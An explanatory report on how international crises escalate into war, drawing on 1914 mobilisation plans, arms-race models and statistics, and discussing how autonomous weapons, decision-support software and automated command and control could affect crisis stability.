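# How crises escalate when states race to field military AI

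## What turns a crisis into a war

Crisis escalation is the process by which a dispute between states intensifies or draws in more states, sometimes until it becomes a war. Historians, political scientists and military planners study why some confrontations end in a settlement and others in fighting on a scale that few of those involved expected. Part of that work now concerns artificial intelligence (AI), because armed forces are putting it into weapons, software that advises commanders, and the systems that carry warnings and orders.

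Writers on crisis escalation often return to July 1914. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary, with a German promise of support, sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July, intending a small war between the two countries. A week later Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain.

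Accounts of how a Balkan quarrel became the First World War often blame three mechanisms. General staffs had fixed their war plans in advance, so leaders could start a plan but not easily change or stop it. Mobilisation, the calling up of reservists and moving of armies by rail, seemed to reward whoever began first. And many leaders had come to think that a great war was coming whatever they did, an attitude this report calls fatalism.

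Historians dispute how much these three mechanisms explain. On the most extreme account, nobody wanted war in 1914, and each army's precautions prompted the next army's until war began. On a milder one, the fighting could have stayed local if the militaries had not pressed to widen it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, treats this whole picture as distorted and says Schelling and his colleagues based their fear of accidental nuclear war on it. According to the essay, most historians today think the war resulted from a deliberate political process that mobilisation schedules and military technology did not determine on their own. The three mechanisms could still have mattered, since a government that deliberately chooses war may choose it sooner, or choose a bigger one, because of its existing military plans.

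### Crisis and escalation

In their dataset *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) count a state as being in a foreign policy crisis when its highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. Because this definition depends on perception, one government can be in a crisis while its rival thinks it is conducting ordinary business. The time limit can come from an enemy's ultimatum, but it can also come from the state's own military machinery.

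*Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century*, from CISSM at the University of Maryland, places a crisis midway between peace and war. Both sides threaten and negotiate at once, and steps that seem routine to the officers preparing their forces may interfere with diplomacy.

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a study that the American research institute RAND wrote for the US Air Force, defines escalation (slightly shortened here) as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. One side can therefore cross a threshold without knowing it, because the threshold depends on how the other side sees an action rather than on any physical fact about the weapon used. During NATO's air campaign in Bosnia in 1995, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target simply because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise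 missiles in that conflict before, took them for a major escalation.

Strategists have long pictured escalation as a ladder. The best-known version, by the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs. *Dangerous Thresholds* objects to this image because nobody can fall up a ladder, but states can escalate without meaning to. It compares escalation instead to a mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. The mountainside also fits the historical record, in which escalation sometimes happens by accident but accidental de-escalation is practically unknown. HCSS, a Dutch research centre, observes that once a crisis has begun, not losing becomes a goal in itself.

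*Dangerous Thresholds* separates three ways in which a conflict can escalate.

**Deliberate escalation** occurs when leaders choose to take a step that they know the other side will, or may, see as escalation. In the First World War, for example, Germany waged unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the campaign brought the United States into the war much faster than Germany had anticipated.

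**Inadvertent escalation** happens when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. In late 1950 United Nations forces, having driven the North Korean army out of the South, pushed on into North Korea. Officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal its intentions, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the point. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. For forty years scholars thought the trigger had been the advance towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. Later work in Chinese records suggests that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, much further south, so it is not surprising that commanders missed it at the time.

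**Accidental escalation** starts with an event that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing of British cities.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a deliberate step but not an inadvertent one, because a state that escalates inadvertently does not know it is crossing the other side's threshold. Information about where those thresholds lie can help prevent this. Preventing accidents takes training, discipline and reliable equipment. These remedies can conflict, because forces held at high readiness to deter an attack have more chances to make a mistake.

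Real cases can mix different kinds of escalation. In 1914 Germany ordered a mobilisation plan that sent troops into Belgium, which triggered Britain's treaty commitment to Belgium while German diplomats were still trying to keep Britain out of the war. If a false report leads a government to retaliate against an attack that never took place, the decision is deliberate but the cause looks like an accident. This mixed case matters in practice because warning software can produce such false reports.

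Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, finds that few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. He also points to restraint under provocation, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders did not retaliate after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. This is a fair warning against expecting every border incident to start a major war. But his finding concerns unauthorised wars, which are a much narrower class than inadvertent escalation. China's intervention in Korea, for example, surprised the Americans even though Mao's government had authorised it.

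### Crisis stability and the reasons to strike first

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first out of fear that the other will. A little arithmetic shows what this depends on. Suppose a government values continued peace at P, a war that it starts itself at F, and a war that the enemy starts at S. Peace is best and being struck first is worst, so P > F > S. Suppose also that the government puts the chance of an enemy attack, if it waits, at q. Waiting is then worth (1 − q)P + qS, and striking is the better bet when

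q > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose a government values peace at 0, a war it starts at −60 and a war the enemy starts at −100. It should wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If a new weapon makes being hit first far worse, say −300, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, although nobody has become more aggressive. The enemy can make the same calculation. Each side knows that the other now needs less provocation to strike, which is a reason to think an attack more likely, so even mild suspicion can keep growing.

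Two of the mechanisms from 1914 fit directly into this inequality. An advantage to the side that mobilises or attacks first widens the gap between F and S and so lowers the threshold. Fatalism raises q, and if a government is certain that war is coming, any first-mover advantage is reason enough to strike. Fixed plans work differently, by removing the options between waiting and attacking, such as a partial mobilisation or a pause. The inequality leaves out politics, meaning what the quarrel is about and what each side would accept to end it. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes this omission its main criticism of the Cold War theory of stability.

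*Striking First* (RAND, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of first strike made out of fear. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to attack and would rather hit first than second, and preventively when it expects the enemy to grow stronger and would rather fight now than later. After 2002, American officials blurred the two by calling both "preemption". Pre-emption depends on judging the enemy's intentions within days or hours, while prevention depends on forecasting the enemy's strength over years.

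The standard example of pre-emption is the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel, expecting a coordinated Arab assault, destroyed much of the Egyptian and Syrian air forces on the ground. *Striking First* calls it arguably the only unambiguously pre-emptive war in a century. That rarity is a reason to lower estimates of how often the fear of a first strike starts a war by itself. Preventive wars are more common, though still infrequent. The same study counts the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as one.

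Germany had both motives in 1914. Its leaders believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too strong to beat and that Austria-Hungary, their only major ally, would keep weakening. They also thought a European war was inevitable, so fighting in 1914 looked better than fighting later. They overestimated Russia's growth, but they acted on what they believed. Once the crisis had begun, Germany, Russia and France each wanted to move before the enemy did, because of a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. The inequality also covers the preventive motive if S stands for a later war on worse terms and q for the chance that such a war will come. With either motive, believing that war is inevitable makes attacking now more attractive.

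### The security dilemma

These calculations depend on interpreting a rival's motives, and a state can see that its rival is arming but not that it is doing so out of fear. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, measures that a state takes for its own defence make other states less secure, and they respond with measures of their own. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, follows the political scientist Robert Jervis in tracing the dilemma's severity to how easy attack is compared with defence and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Where attack is easy and the weapons look alike, even a government with no aggressive aims has reason to assume the worst of its neighbour.

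A conflict in which one side wants to expand can look from outside much like one driven by mutual fear. Germany invaded the Balkans in 1941 partly because it feared an Allied counterattack on its flank, but that fear was for the success of its planned conquest of the Soviet Union. No promise of good behaviour from the Balkan states would have removed the motive. The test is whether both sides would settle for what they have if each could trust the other to do the same. If they would, reassurance helps and threats make matters worse. If one side is bent on conquest, reassurance may invite an attack and a credible threat may prevent it. Governments seldom know which situation they are in, and historians still argue about 1914 even with the archives open.

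The dilemma continues after shooting starts. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen considered a purely conventional war in Europe. NATO would naturally have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic. Moscow might then have feared losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability, and might have used its nuclear weapons before they were destroyed. Posen argued that the confusion of battle, or "fog of war", and military doctrines that favour the offensive could also cause inadvertent escalation.

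Johnson applies the framework to AI. A force that depends on digital information fights better with it but is helpless without it, so each side gains a reason to attack the other's networks early. This dependence creates more of the danger than the new capability does. Having less time to decide also makes a misreading harder to correct. The argument is plausible, but it is an extension of Cold War theory, not a finding about how officers behave. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson acknowledges that the effect of AI-assisted disinformation in a nuclear crisis remains untested.

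### Three military uses of AI

"Military AI" covers machines that do very different work. When studying escalation, it is best to sort them by where in the process a human decides.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts this with a patrol of soldiers on a contested border. Soldiers can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can even disregard an order that no longer fits the situation. An autonomous system in the same place commits its government to actions specified beforehand. The report also claimed that even the most advanced systems could not understand broad guidance at all. That is no longer true as stated, because language models can take instructions in ordinary prose.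 It is harder to say whether a machine would interpret such an order as its commander meant it in a situation that neither had met before.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions, but a commander still decides. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This risk is worst where the system has had the least data to learn from, as with nuclear attacks. But decision support is also the use with the clearest promise. CNAS acknowledges that AI might make military strength easier to judge and so prevent some miscalculations. A system can make the estimate of q in the earlier sum more accurate or less accurate, and the officer using it may be unable to tell which.

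States can also automate parts of command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which they direct their forces. Software then performs a step that a person used to perform, such as raising an alert level or passing on an order. A program that shows an officer a 90 per cent estimate of a missile attack is decision support, while one that orders retaliation based on that estimate is automation. With automation, the last human decision may have been made years earlier by whoever approved the design. The distinction can blur in practice, since an officer who has thirty seconds to object and never does has little part in the decision.

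Speed affects all of these uses. Chinese writers have imagined a "battlefield singularity" and American writers a "hyperwar", in which combat moves too fast for people to control and armies hand decisions to machines because they expect their rivals to do the same. CNAS presented this as a hypothesis in 2021.

Any of these uses could recreate the mechanisms of 1914, weaken them, or add a new one. Software recreates the fixed plan if leaders who learn something new cannot change or halt the response in time, and weakens that mechanism if it includes a way to stop, which the railway timetables of 1914 lacked. An AI system recreates the pressure to mobilise if it increases the advantage of striking first, and relieves that pressure if it makes forces harder to surprise. It encourages fatalism if governments conclude from a rival's programme that a clash, or a dangerous race, is inevitable. The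 most likely new mechanism is an exchange between two automated systems, each reacting to the other as designed, in which the fighting grows before either government has decided anything.

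## Do arms races lead to war?

A security dilemma that lasts for years can produce an arms race, in which each rival builds up its weapons partly in response to the other. In a classic 1958 essay, the American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that races to build more weapons grew more dangerous the longer they ran, because they strained each side's economy. He worried less about races to develop new technology.

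In an arms race, each side would have bought less if the other had bought less. Plenty of military spending happens for other reasons. An air force that replaces its fighters because they are wearing out is modernising, and would do so even if its neighbour bought nothing. If one state arms quickly while its rival carries on as before, that is a one-sided build-up. Identifying a race therefore requires knowing each side's motives, which budgets do not show. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, blames the difficulty of capturing motives for a stalemate in the research. Most statistical studies check only whether two rivals' spending rose quickly at the same time.

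### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who died in 1953, devised the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. If x and y are the armaments of two states, then

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add arms. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure fatigue, the burden of existing arms that slows a state's buildup more as its stock grows. The terms g and h stand for grievances, the reasons a state arms regardless of what its rival owns, such as a territorial claim or an old enmity. If k and l are both zero, neither state is reacting to the other and there is no race, however much they buy. According to *Lewis F Richardson*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), there is some evidence that models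 of this type fit the military spending of India and Pakistan.

Whether the race settles down depends on how strongly each state reacts to the other. Suppose state X adds one unit of arms. State Y eventually adds l/b units in reply, and X answers with k/a times that amount, so each full round multiplies the increase by kl/ab. If kl < ab, each round adds less than the one before, and both arsenals settle at fixed levels. If kl > ab, each round adds more, and any positive grievance starts a build-up that never stops.

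Suppose two identical states each have a cost coefficient a = 1 and a grievance g = 1. If the reaction coefficient k is 0.9, each state's arms change at a rate of 1 − 0.1x, which reaches zero when x = 10. A state that ignored its rival would stop at 1, so nine-tenths of its arsenal is a reaction to the other side. If k = 1.1, the rate is 1 + 0.1x, which is positive at every level. Starting from nothing, each state has about 17 units after ten periods, 64 after twenty and 191 after thirty. Doubling the grievance in the k = 0.9 case raises the resting level from 10 to 20, but the race still levels off. In this model, settling part of a quarrel leaves two rivals with fewer weapons, but stopping a runaway race requires weaker reactions or heavier costs.

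Richardson's equations have no term for war. A critic, Professor Piaggio, pointed out to him that infinite military spending looks more like bankruptcy than war. Richardson replied that no state had ever gone bankrupt from an arms race, and suggested that the strain might become so great that people would find the outbreak of war a relief. But he gave no way to tell how much strain that would take.

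The model also leaves out crises and choices. Arms rise smoothly, and no government can issue an ultimatum, bluff, bargain or attack. Richardson said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. Later theorists added the decision to attack, but Fearon, a political scientist, notes that several of their models allow only one round of arming, so they are poorly suited to studying how a race develops. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* treats a conflict as a sequence of decisions and shows that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war. In some circumstances, the absence of a race can even lead to violence.

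Richardson applied his ideas to history, with mixed results. He calculated that a slightly milder arms race among the European powers might have prevented the First World War, which few historians would accept. He also thought that cooperation, which he measured by trade, could offset the threat from armaments, yet trade between the rival alliances was growing before 1914. He searched historians' accounts of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929 and found an arms race mentioned in only ten, though he suspected that the historians had missed some.

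### Counting disputes and wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, started the modern statistical argument. He studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, he calculated how fast the two sides' military spending had been growing beforehand, smoothed out the yearly jumps, and multiplied the two growth rates together. He counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed a race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of escalation, and discussed what this meant for the debate over SALT II, a proposed US-Soviet treaty to limit nuclear weapons.

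Wallace's result was implausibly strong, and other researchers soon found problems with it. They could not reproduce his index, which he never made public. Because he multiplied the two states' growth rates, a one-sided build-up could also score as high as a race. Growth of 20 per cent on one side and 2 per cent on the other gives the same product as 8 per cent and 5 per cent. The most serious objection was that he split each world war into pairs of opposing states and counted each pair separately, so much of his evidence came from two events. Germany's wars with France and Russia in 1914, for example, were not independent, so they should not count as two confirmations.

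Diehl (1983), in an article also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, revised the index and the coding and re-examined disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only 25 per cent of the disputes after a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 per cent of the wars had no arms race before them. Disputes without a race became wars about 14 per cent of the time, and with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. The findings were similar in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and they did not change when Diehl allowed for one-sided build-ups.

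Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, investigated why earlier studies disagreed by applying different measures of an arms race to different lists of disputes. She found a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation in every combination. Critics had assumed that removing the controversial pairs from the world wars would weaken the link, but it made little difference. The table compares one of her tests, which used Diehl's measure on a larger set of major-power disputes, with the two earlier results.

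| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races and war were unrelated, a gap as wide as Sample's would turn up by chance about three times in ten thousand. That calculation assumes that the disputes are independent, but rivals often quarrel repeatedly. Sample also found that many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that fought each other within five years. This suggests that the earlier counts stopped too soon, although other events during those five years may have led to the fighting.

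Her results shifted the debate from whether a link exists to what explains it. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious, with something else causing both the arms races and the wars. Nearly all of this evidence came from the great powers, and Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, warned against assuming that smaller states behave the same way.

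### The selection problem

Governments that expect to fight each other buy weapons, and they are also the most likely to go to war. Eritrea and Ethiopia, for example, arguably began arming against each other in 1996 and went to war in 1998. A table of disputes would list this as an arms race that led to war, whether the weapons helped to cause the war or the two governments were simply preparing for a fight they already expected. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* finds that races are most likely when rivals are competing over something that matters a great deal to them. States also tend to fight over such things, which makes it even harder to tell whether the race contributed to the war.

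A study that starts from a list of disputes also misses cases where an arms race frightened both sides into avoiding one. Imagine 100 pairs of rivals that race and 100 that do not. Among the racing pairs, 20 have a dispute and 5 of those disputes become wars, while among the others, 60 have a dispute and 6 become wars. Such a study would make racing look dangerous, because 25 per cent of the racing pairs' disputes escalate compared with 10 per cent of the others', even though slightly fewer racing pairs go to war (5 rather than 6).

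Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that see each other as threatening competitors, between 1816 and 1993. They identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed, so that races that kept the peace would be counted too. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. Because existing hostility might explain both the arming and the fighting, the researchers also modelled the start of disputes separately from their escalation, and still found no evidence that arms races deter conflict.

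This evidence is better than any count of disputes, but it does not fully answer the objection about expectations. A statistical model can correct only for measured factors, and no dataset records how strongly a government in 1897 expected a war. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl returned to the question by studying arms races within rivalries. Researchers still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does.

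A more recent working paper, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), points the other way, at least at first sight. It uses data on 161 countries over 75 years, comparing each country with itself at other times and adjusting for changes that affected every country in a given year. Higher spending was not associated with more conflict in the short run, and a 12 per cent increase was associated with a chance of conflict about 2 per cent lower ten years later. That reduction is relative, so a 26 per cent chance would fall to about 25.5 per cent. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the true reduction may be larger, because governments that foresee a war spend more beforehand, which makes spending look more dangerous than it is.

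But Benmelech and Monteiro's paper measures military spending, which includes modernisation and one-sided build-ups, and most of its conflicts are civil wars. Spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states. When they looked at pairs of countries and counted only direct fighting between them, they again found no significant effect. A decline in conflict appeared only when they also counted indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, and that test covered just 61 conflicts. In the data up to 1997, the short-run link between spending and conflict was positive. The paper is a good reason to doubt that military budgets in general lead to war, but it is much weaker evidence about two hostile states arming against each other.

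### Nuclear weapons and the correlation

The United States and the Soviet Union carried on the largest arms race in history for four decades, and none of their many disputes became a direct war. Cases like this weaken the correlation between arms races and war in any dataset that runs past 1945. In 2012 Susan Sample published findings suggesting that nuclear weapons may reduce any instability that arms races produce.

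The inequality from the previous section shows how an arms race could affect the risk of war. Suppose peace is worth 0, being struck first is worth −1,000, and striking first is worth −950 because the enemy can still retaliate. A government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 95 per cent likely. If new weapons let it destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, so that striking first is worth only −200, the threshold drops to 20 per cent. A nuclear arms race can therefore make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on whether each side keeps its second-strike capability. The theorists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito went further and argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races lead to war. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that their result depends on questionable assumptions about when a government would launch a nuclear attack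 and what a nuclear war would be like.

I would not lean heavily on the Cold War record in any case.

It comes largely from one pair of states, and a count of wars would treat a nuclear war the same as a short border war.

### What a build-up predicts about a crisis

In Sample's data, a dispute between major powers was about three times as likely to become a war if the two had been in an arms race. Yet roughly three-quarters of the disputes after a race did not become wars, and 17 of the 31 wars had no race before them. A mutual build-up is therefore a reason to take the next crisis more seriously, but a poor basis for predicting how it will end. It can serve as a warning even if the weapons themselves do no harm, because it shows that two governments are willing to spend heavily on their quarrel. Whether limiting the weapons would make war less likely depends on whether arms races help cause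 wars, which the statistics have not settled.

If war does come, the build-up may make it deadlier. Benmelech and Monteiro find that a 12 per cent increase in the participants' combined spending is associated with 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year.

The risk of war also depends on what the money buys. The government in the earlier example had a threshold of 60 per cent for striking first. If both sides spend their money on mines and fortifications, starting a war becomes less attractive. If this lowered the value of a war the government started from −60 to −90, its threshold would rise to 90 per cent. If both sides spend the same sum on powerful forces that an enemy could destroy in a surprise attack, the threshold falls instead. A race can also leave one side expecting to fall behind, which gives it a motive for preventive war. The two sides' budgets could be the same in all these cases.

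## War plans that fix the response in advance

Two armies with the same budget can pose very different dangers in a crisis, depending on what their staffs have planned to do. The war plans of 1914 were pre-committed response plans, fixed before the crisis and hard for leaders to change or stop. *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, is dated 1 August. It orders the army and navy to prepare for war under the existing mobilisation plans and sets 2 August as the first day. The General Staff had already worked out the rest, so little remained for leaders to do.

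Such a plan has four properties, each a matter of degree. It leaves leaders who dislike it few other options. It depends on speed, so hesitation may ruin it. Its important details are secret from the civilians who conduct diplomacy. It also interlocks with the rival's plan, so carrying it out gives the other side a reason to carry out its own.

A government can use, adapt or ignore an ordinary contingency plan, and any competent military staff keeps several. Until 1913, Germany had one plan for attacking France first and another, the Great Eastern Deployment, for sending its main force against Russia. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, cancelled the eastern plan that year. According to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021), this in effect meant Germany could not fight Russia without fighting France first. The western plan had been one contingency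 among others, but it became a commitment because Germany stopped keeping the alternative up to date.

An alliance promise commits a government to a partner but not to a particular operation. Hamilton and Herwig (2004) argue in *Decisions for War, 1914–1917* that no treaty obliged any of the great powers to choose war in the summer of 1914. Italy was allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but it judged that Austria had provoked the conflict and stayed neutral. Even Britain's guarantee to Belgium left room for argument. In 1870 the prime minister, William Gladstone, had rejected the idea that a guarantee binds its signatories whatever the circumstances. Only the Franco-Russian alliance came close to a military plan, since it required both partners to mobilise if a member of the opposing alliance did.

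States can also widen their alliance commitments to fit their war plans. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg Monarchy, describes how the Austrian chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, accepted the German plan in talks before the war. In the same talks, he secured an understanding that the alliance would apply even if one partner was the aggressor.

### The German and Russian plans

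Germany lay between France and Russia, which together had more men but mobilised more slowly. The General Staff therefore planned to defeat France within weeks by marching through Belgium, then turn east before Russia had brought up its full strength. According to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera in *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), German planners assumed that France would attack anyway if Germany fought Russia. They also expected a campaign in France to be decided quickly, while one in Russia might never end, and believed Britain could not send enough troops in time to matter. Under this plan, a war over Serbia would begin with an invasion of Belgium.

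The German invasion had to pass through Liège, a fortified Belgian city that controlled a vital railway junction. The army needed the city's bridges and tunnels intact, so it had to arrive before the Belgians prepared their defences. According to *August 3, 1914*, an account of the opening of the campaign, the staff devised the surprise attack in 1911, after deciding not to march through the Netherlands as well. German mobilisation therefore included an attack. Other armies could, at least in principle, mobilise and wait at the frontier, but the German army would lose its chance to take Liège by surprise if it waited.

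The staff kept the Liège attack so secret that the Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know of it, and possibly the Kaiser did not either. Van Evera's lecture notes, *The Origins of the First World War, Part I*, state that the Chancellor found out on 31 July. *Railroads During Mobilization* states that he learned only on 1 August how far the mobilisation plan and the first operations limited his diplomacy. Either date was too late for him to build a policy around the information, because Russia had already ordered general mobilisation. *The First World War* records that on 26 July, two days before Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Moltke drafted the demand that Belgium let German troops through.

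Russia's leaders wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without threatening Germany, and on 28 July 1914 they announced a partial mobilisation against Austria alone. Their generals then told them that they had no plan for one. Improvising it would disrupt the railway timetables, and General Yanushkevich, the chief of staff, warned that a general mobilisation could not follow once a partial one had begun. The government had to choose between mobilising against both neighbours and backing down.

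Little direct evidence explains why the officers had prepared no smaller option. Van Evera infers that they expected Germany to join any war against Austria, which made a half-measure look reckless. He also suspects that they exaggerated the practical difficulties, since a general who thinks an option is dangerous has a motive to tell civilians it is impossible.

Together, the two plans could spread a Balkan war across the continent. Russia could not prepare to fight Austria without also preparing to fight Germany, and Germany could not fight Russia without attacking France and Belgium. In *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, Moltke (1914) pressed the Chancellor on 29 July to mobilise against Russia, accepting that France would probably enter the war too.

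### The Kaiser and Moltke on 1 August

On the afternoon of 1 August, with the mobilisation order signed, a message from the German ambassador in London seemed to offer British neutrality if Germany left France alone. The ambassador had misread some vague words from the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey. The delighted Kaiser called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east.

Moltke refused. According to HistoryNet, he answered, "Your Majesty, it cannot be done. The deployment of millions cannot be improvised." He warned that an army sent east would arrive as a disorganised mob without supplies, because the arrangements had taken a year to complete. Barbara Tuchman's popular history *The Guns of August*, quoted by the blog Chicago Boyz (2018), describes his fear that 11,000 trains, scheduled to pass at ten-minute intervals, would end up in a tangle. The Kaiser replied bitterly,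 "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," referring to the elder Moltke, who had led the Prussian army to its victories over Austria and France.

General von Staab, who ran the army's railway division, heard about this conversation only after the war. He wrote a book to show that his division could have turned the trains round. The staff had revised an eastern plan every year until 1913, according to another passage from Tuchman on the blog Weapons and Warfare.

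Staab had his department's reputation to defend, and nobody ever tested his claim. The timetables in the files were also a year old. But Moltke's objection was not only about trains. According to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*, he also told the Kaiser that a march east would let the French attack Germany from behind, a problem that railway expertise could not solve. If he was right about the French, the Kaiser had no good eastern option, even if Moltke was wrong about the trains.

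The Kaiser could delay the plan for some hours, but he could not replace it. He insisted that troops stay out of Luxembourg until he heard from King George V. When the King's telegram cleared up the misunderstanding, the Kaiser told Moltke he could do as he liked.

### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera argues that sensible officers wrote plans like these because they mistakenly believed that attackers would win quickly, a belief he calls the cult of the offensive. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, yet this belief grew steadily stronger among European soldiers and politicians.

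The French general Ferdinand Foch used arithmetic to argue that greater firepower helps the attack, but he treated a man crossing open ground as no easier to hit than a man in a trench. Correcting that error makes his reasoning support the defence. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if better rifles let every man fire ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. Now suppose that each attacker's bullet is only a tenth as likely to hit someone as a defender's. The attackers' 2,000 bullets are then worth 200 of the defenders', which leaves them 800 behind at the slow rate of fire and 8,000 behind at the fast one.

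The belief that attack is easy can produce all four properties of a pre-committed plan. Planners leave out cautious options because they think caution loses wars. They hurry because a small lead seems decisive, and they keep the plan secret because surprise seems so valuable. They also prepare to attack neighbours who might join the war later, because an unguarded frontier looks fatal. Van Evera thinks Germany's plan would have been prudent if attack had been as easy as its planners believed. Because it was not, he thinks Germany should have kept the elder Moltke's later plan, a limited attack on Russia with a defensive line in the west, and the war might then have stayed in eastern Europe.

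The political scientist Jack Snyder, writing in the same issue of the journal *International Security*, attributed the belief to the general staffs themselves. An attacking army can follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's. Offensive plans also bring an army prestige and a claim to more resources. He argued that where civilian control was weak, the military's preference for offense became national strategy.

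Critics have challenged the theory on several grounds. Scott Sagan argued in 1986 that the offensive plans followed from alliances. If Russia had only defended, Germany could have crushed France first and dealt with Russia afterwards, so France needed a Russian ally that could attack. Keir Lieber argued in 2007 that German planners did not expect a short, easy war and that German leaders went to war anyway. Some officers who preferred attack also knew how deadly modern rifles were. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a widely read German military writer, accepted that defence was the stronger form of fighting but insisted that attack was better in a war as a whole.

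Sagan's objection seems the most damaging to Van Evera's remedy. A Russian army that everyone knew could only defend would have frightened Germany less, but it would also have been little use to France. Some of the offensive planning was therefore a reasonable way to support allies. This argument does not justify hiding the Liège attack from the Chancellor, because doing so helped no ally.

### Did rigid plans cause the war?

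The claim that rigid plans cause wars is usually made in a sentence. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. Before the crisis, planners prepare only a large response.
2. In the crisis, leaders want a smaller or different one.
3. They cannot improvise it in time.
4. They think that holding still would be worse than carrying out the plan.
5. Carrying out the plan gives other states a reason to carry out theirs.

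If all five are true, a quarrel that could have stayed local becomes a general war.

In 1914 Germany and Russia had only large responses ready, and these set off others. It is much less clear that their leaders wanted a smaller response. The Russian government wanted one on 28 July, and the Kaiser did for one evening. But Germany had promised to back an Austrian war on Serbia at a time when, by Van Evera's account, most of the Germans involved put the chance of war with Russia at about even. Hamilton and Herwig stress that perhaps five to ten people made the decision in each capital, and that every group knew the conflict could grow. The Tsar and the Kaiser both said no to war during the crisis, but their advisers persuaded them to accept it. The plans gave those advisers a strong argument, but the advisers still had to make it and the two rulers still had to accept it.

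Whether anyone could have improvised a smaller response is still unsettled, as the dispute over Staab's trains shows. Leaders made their decision because they believed their generals, whether or not the generals were right. They thought waiting was worse than acting largely because they believed that attacking gave an advantage. A government that trusts its defences can let the other side begin.

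The Russian evidence is weaker than it looks. Van Evera himself thinks the role of Russia's inflexible plans is overblown, because Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the full one. A workable plan for partial mobilisation might not have prevented the war.

If Germany had kept its eastern plan, France would still have had a treaty duty to mobilise. Its president, Raymond Poincaré, reportedly said on 29 July that avoiding war would be a pity because conditions would never be better. It therefore seems quite possible that France and Russia would have fought Germany and Austria-Hungary even without the western plan, and Van Evera's hope of confining the fighting to the east looks optimistic. The western plan's clearest effect was the invasion of Belgium. Only a small minority of the British Cabinet favoured war at first, and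 without the invasion Grey would probably have found it harder to win a majority.

Historians disagree about how rigid German planning was. Zuber, in *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan*, challenges the usual story that a single master plan, drawn up by Moltke's predecessor Alfred von Schlieffen, governed what the army did in 1914. The debate has run in the journal *War in History* since 2001. It concerns the plan's origins more than the events of August, when the army marched west and had no current plan for doing anything else.

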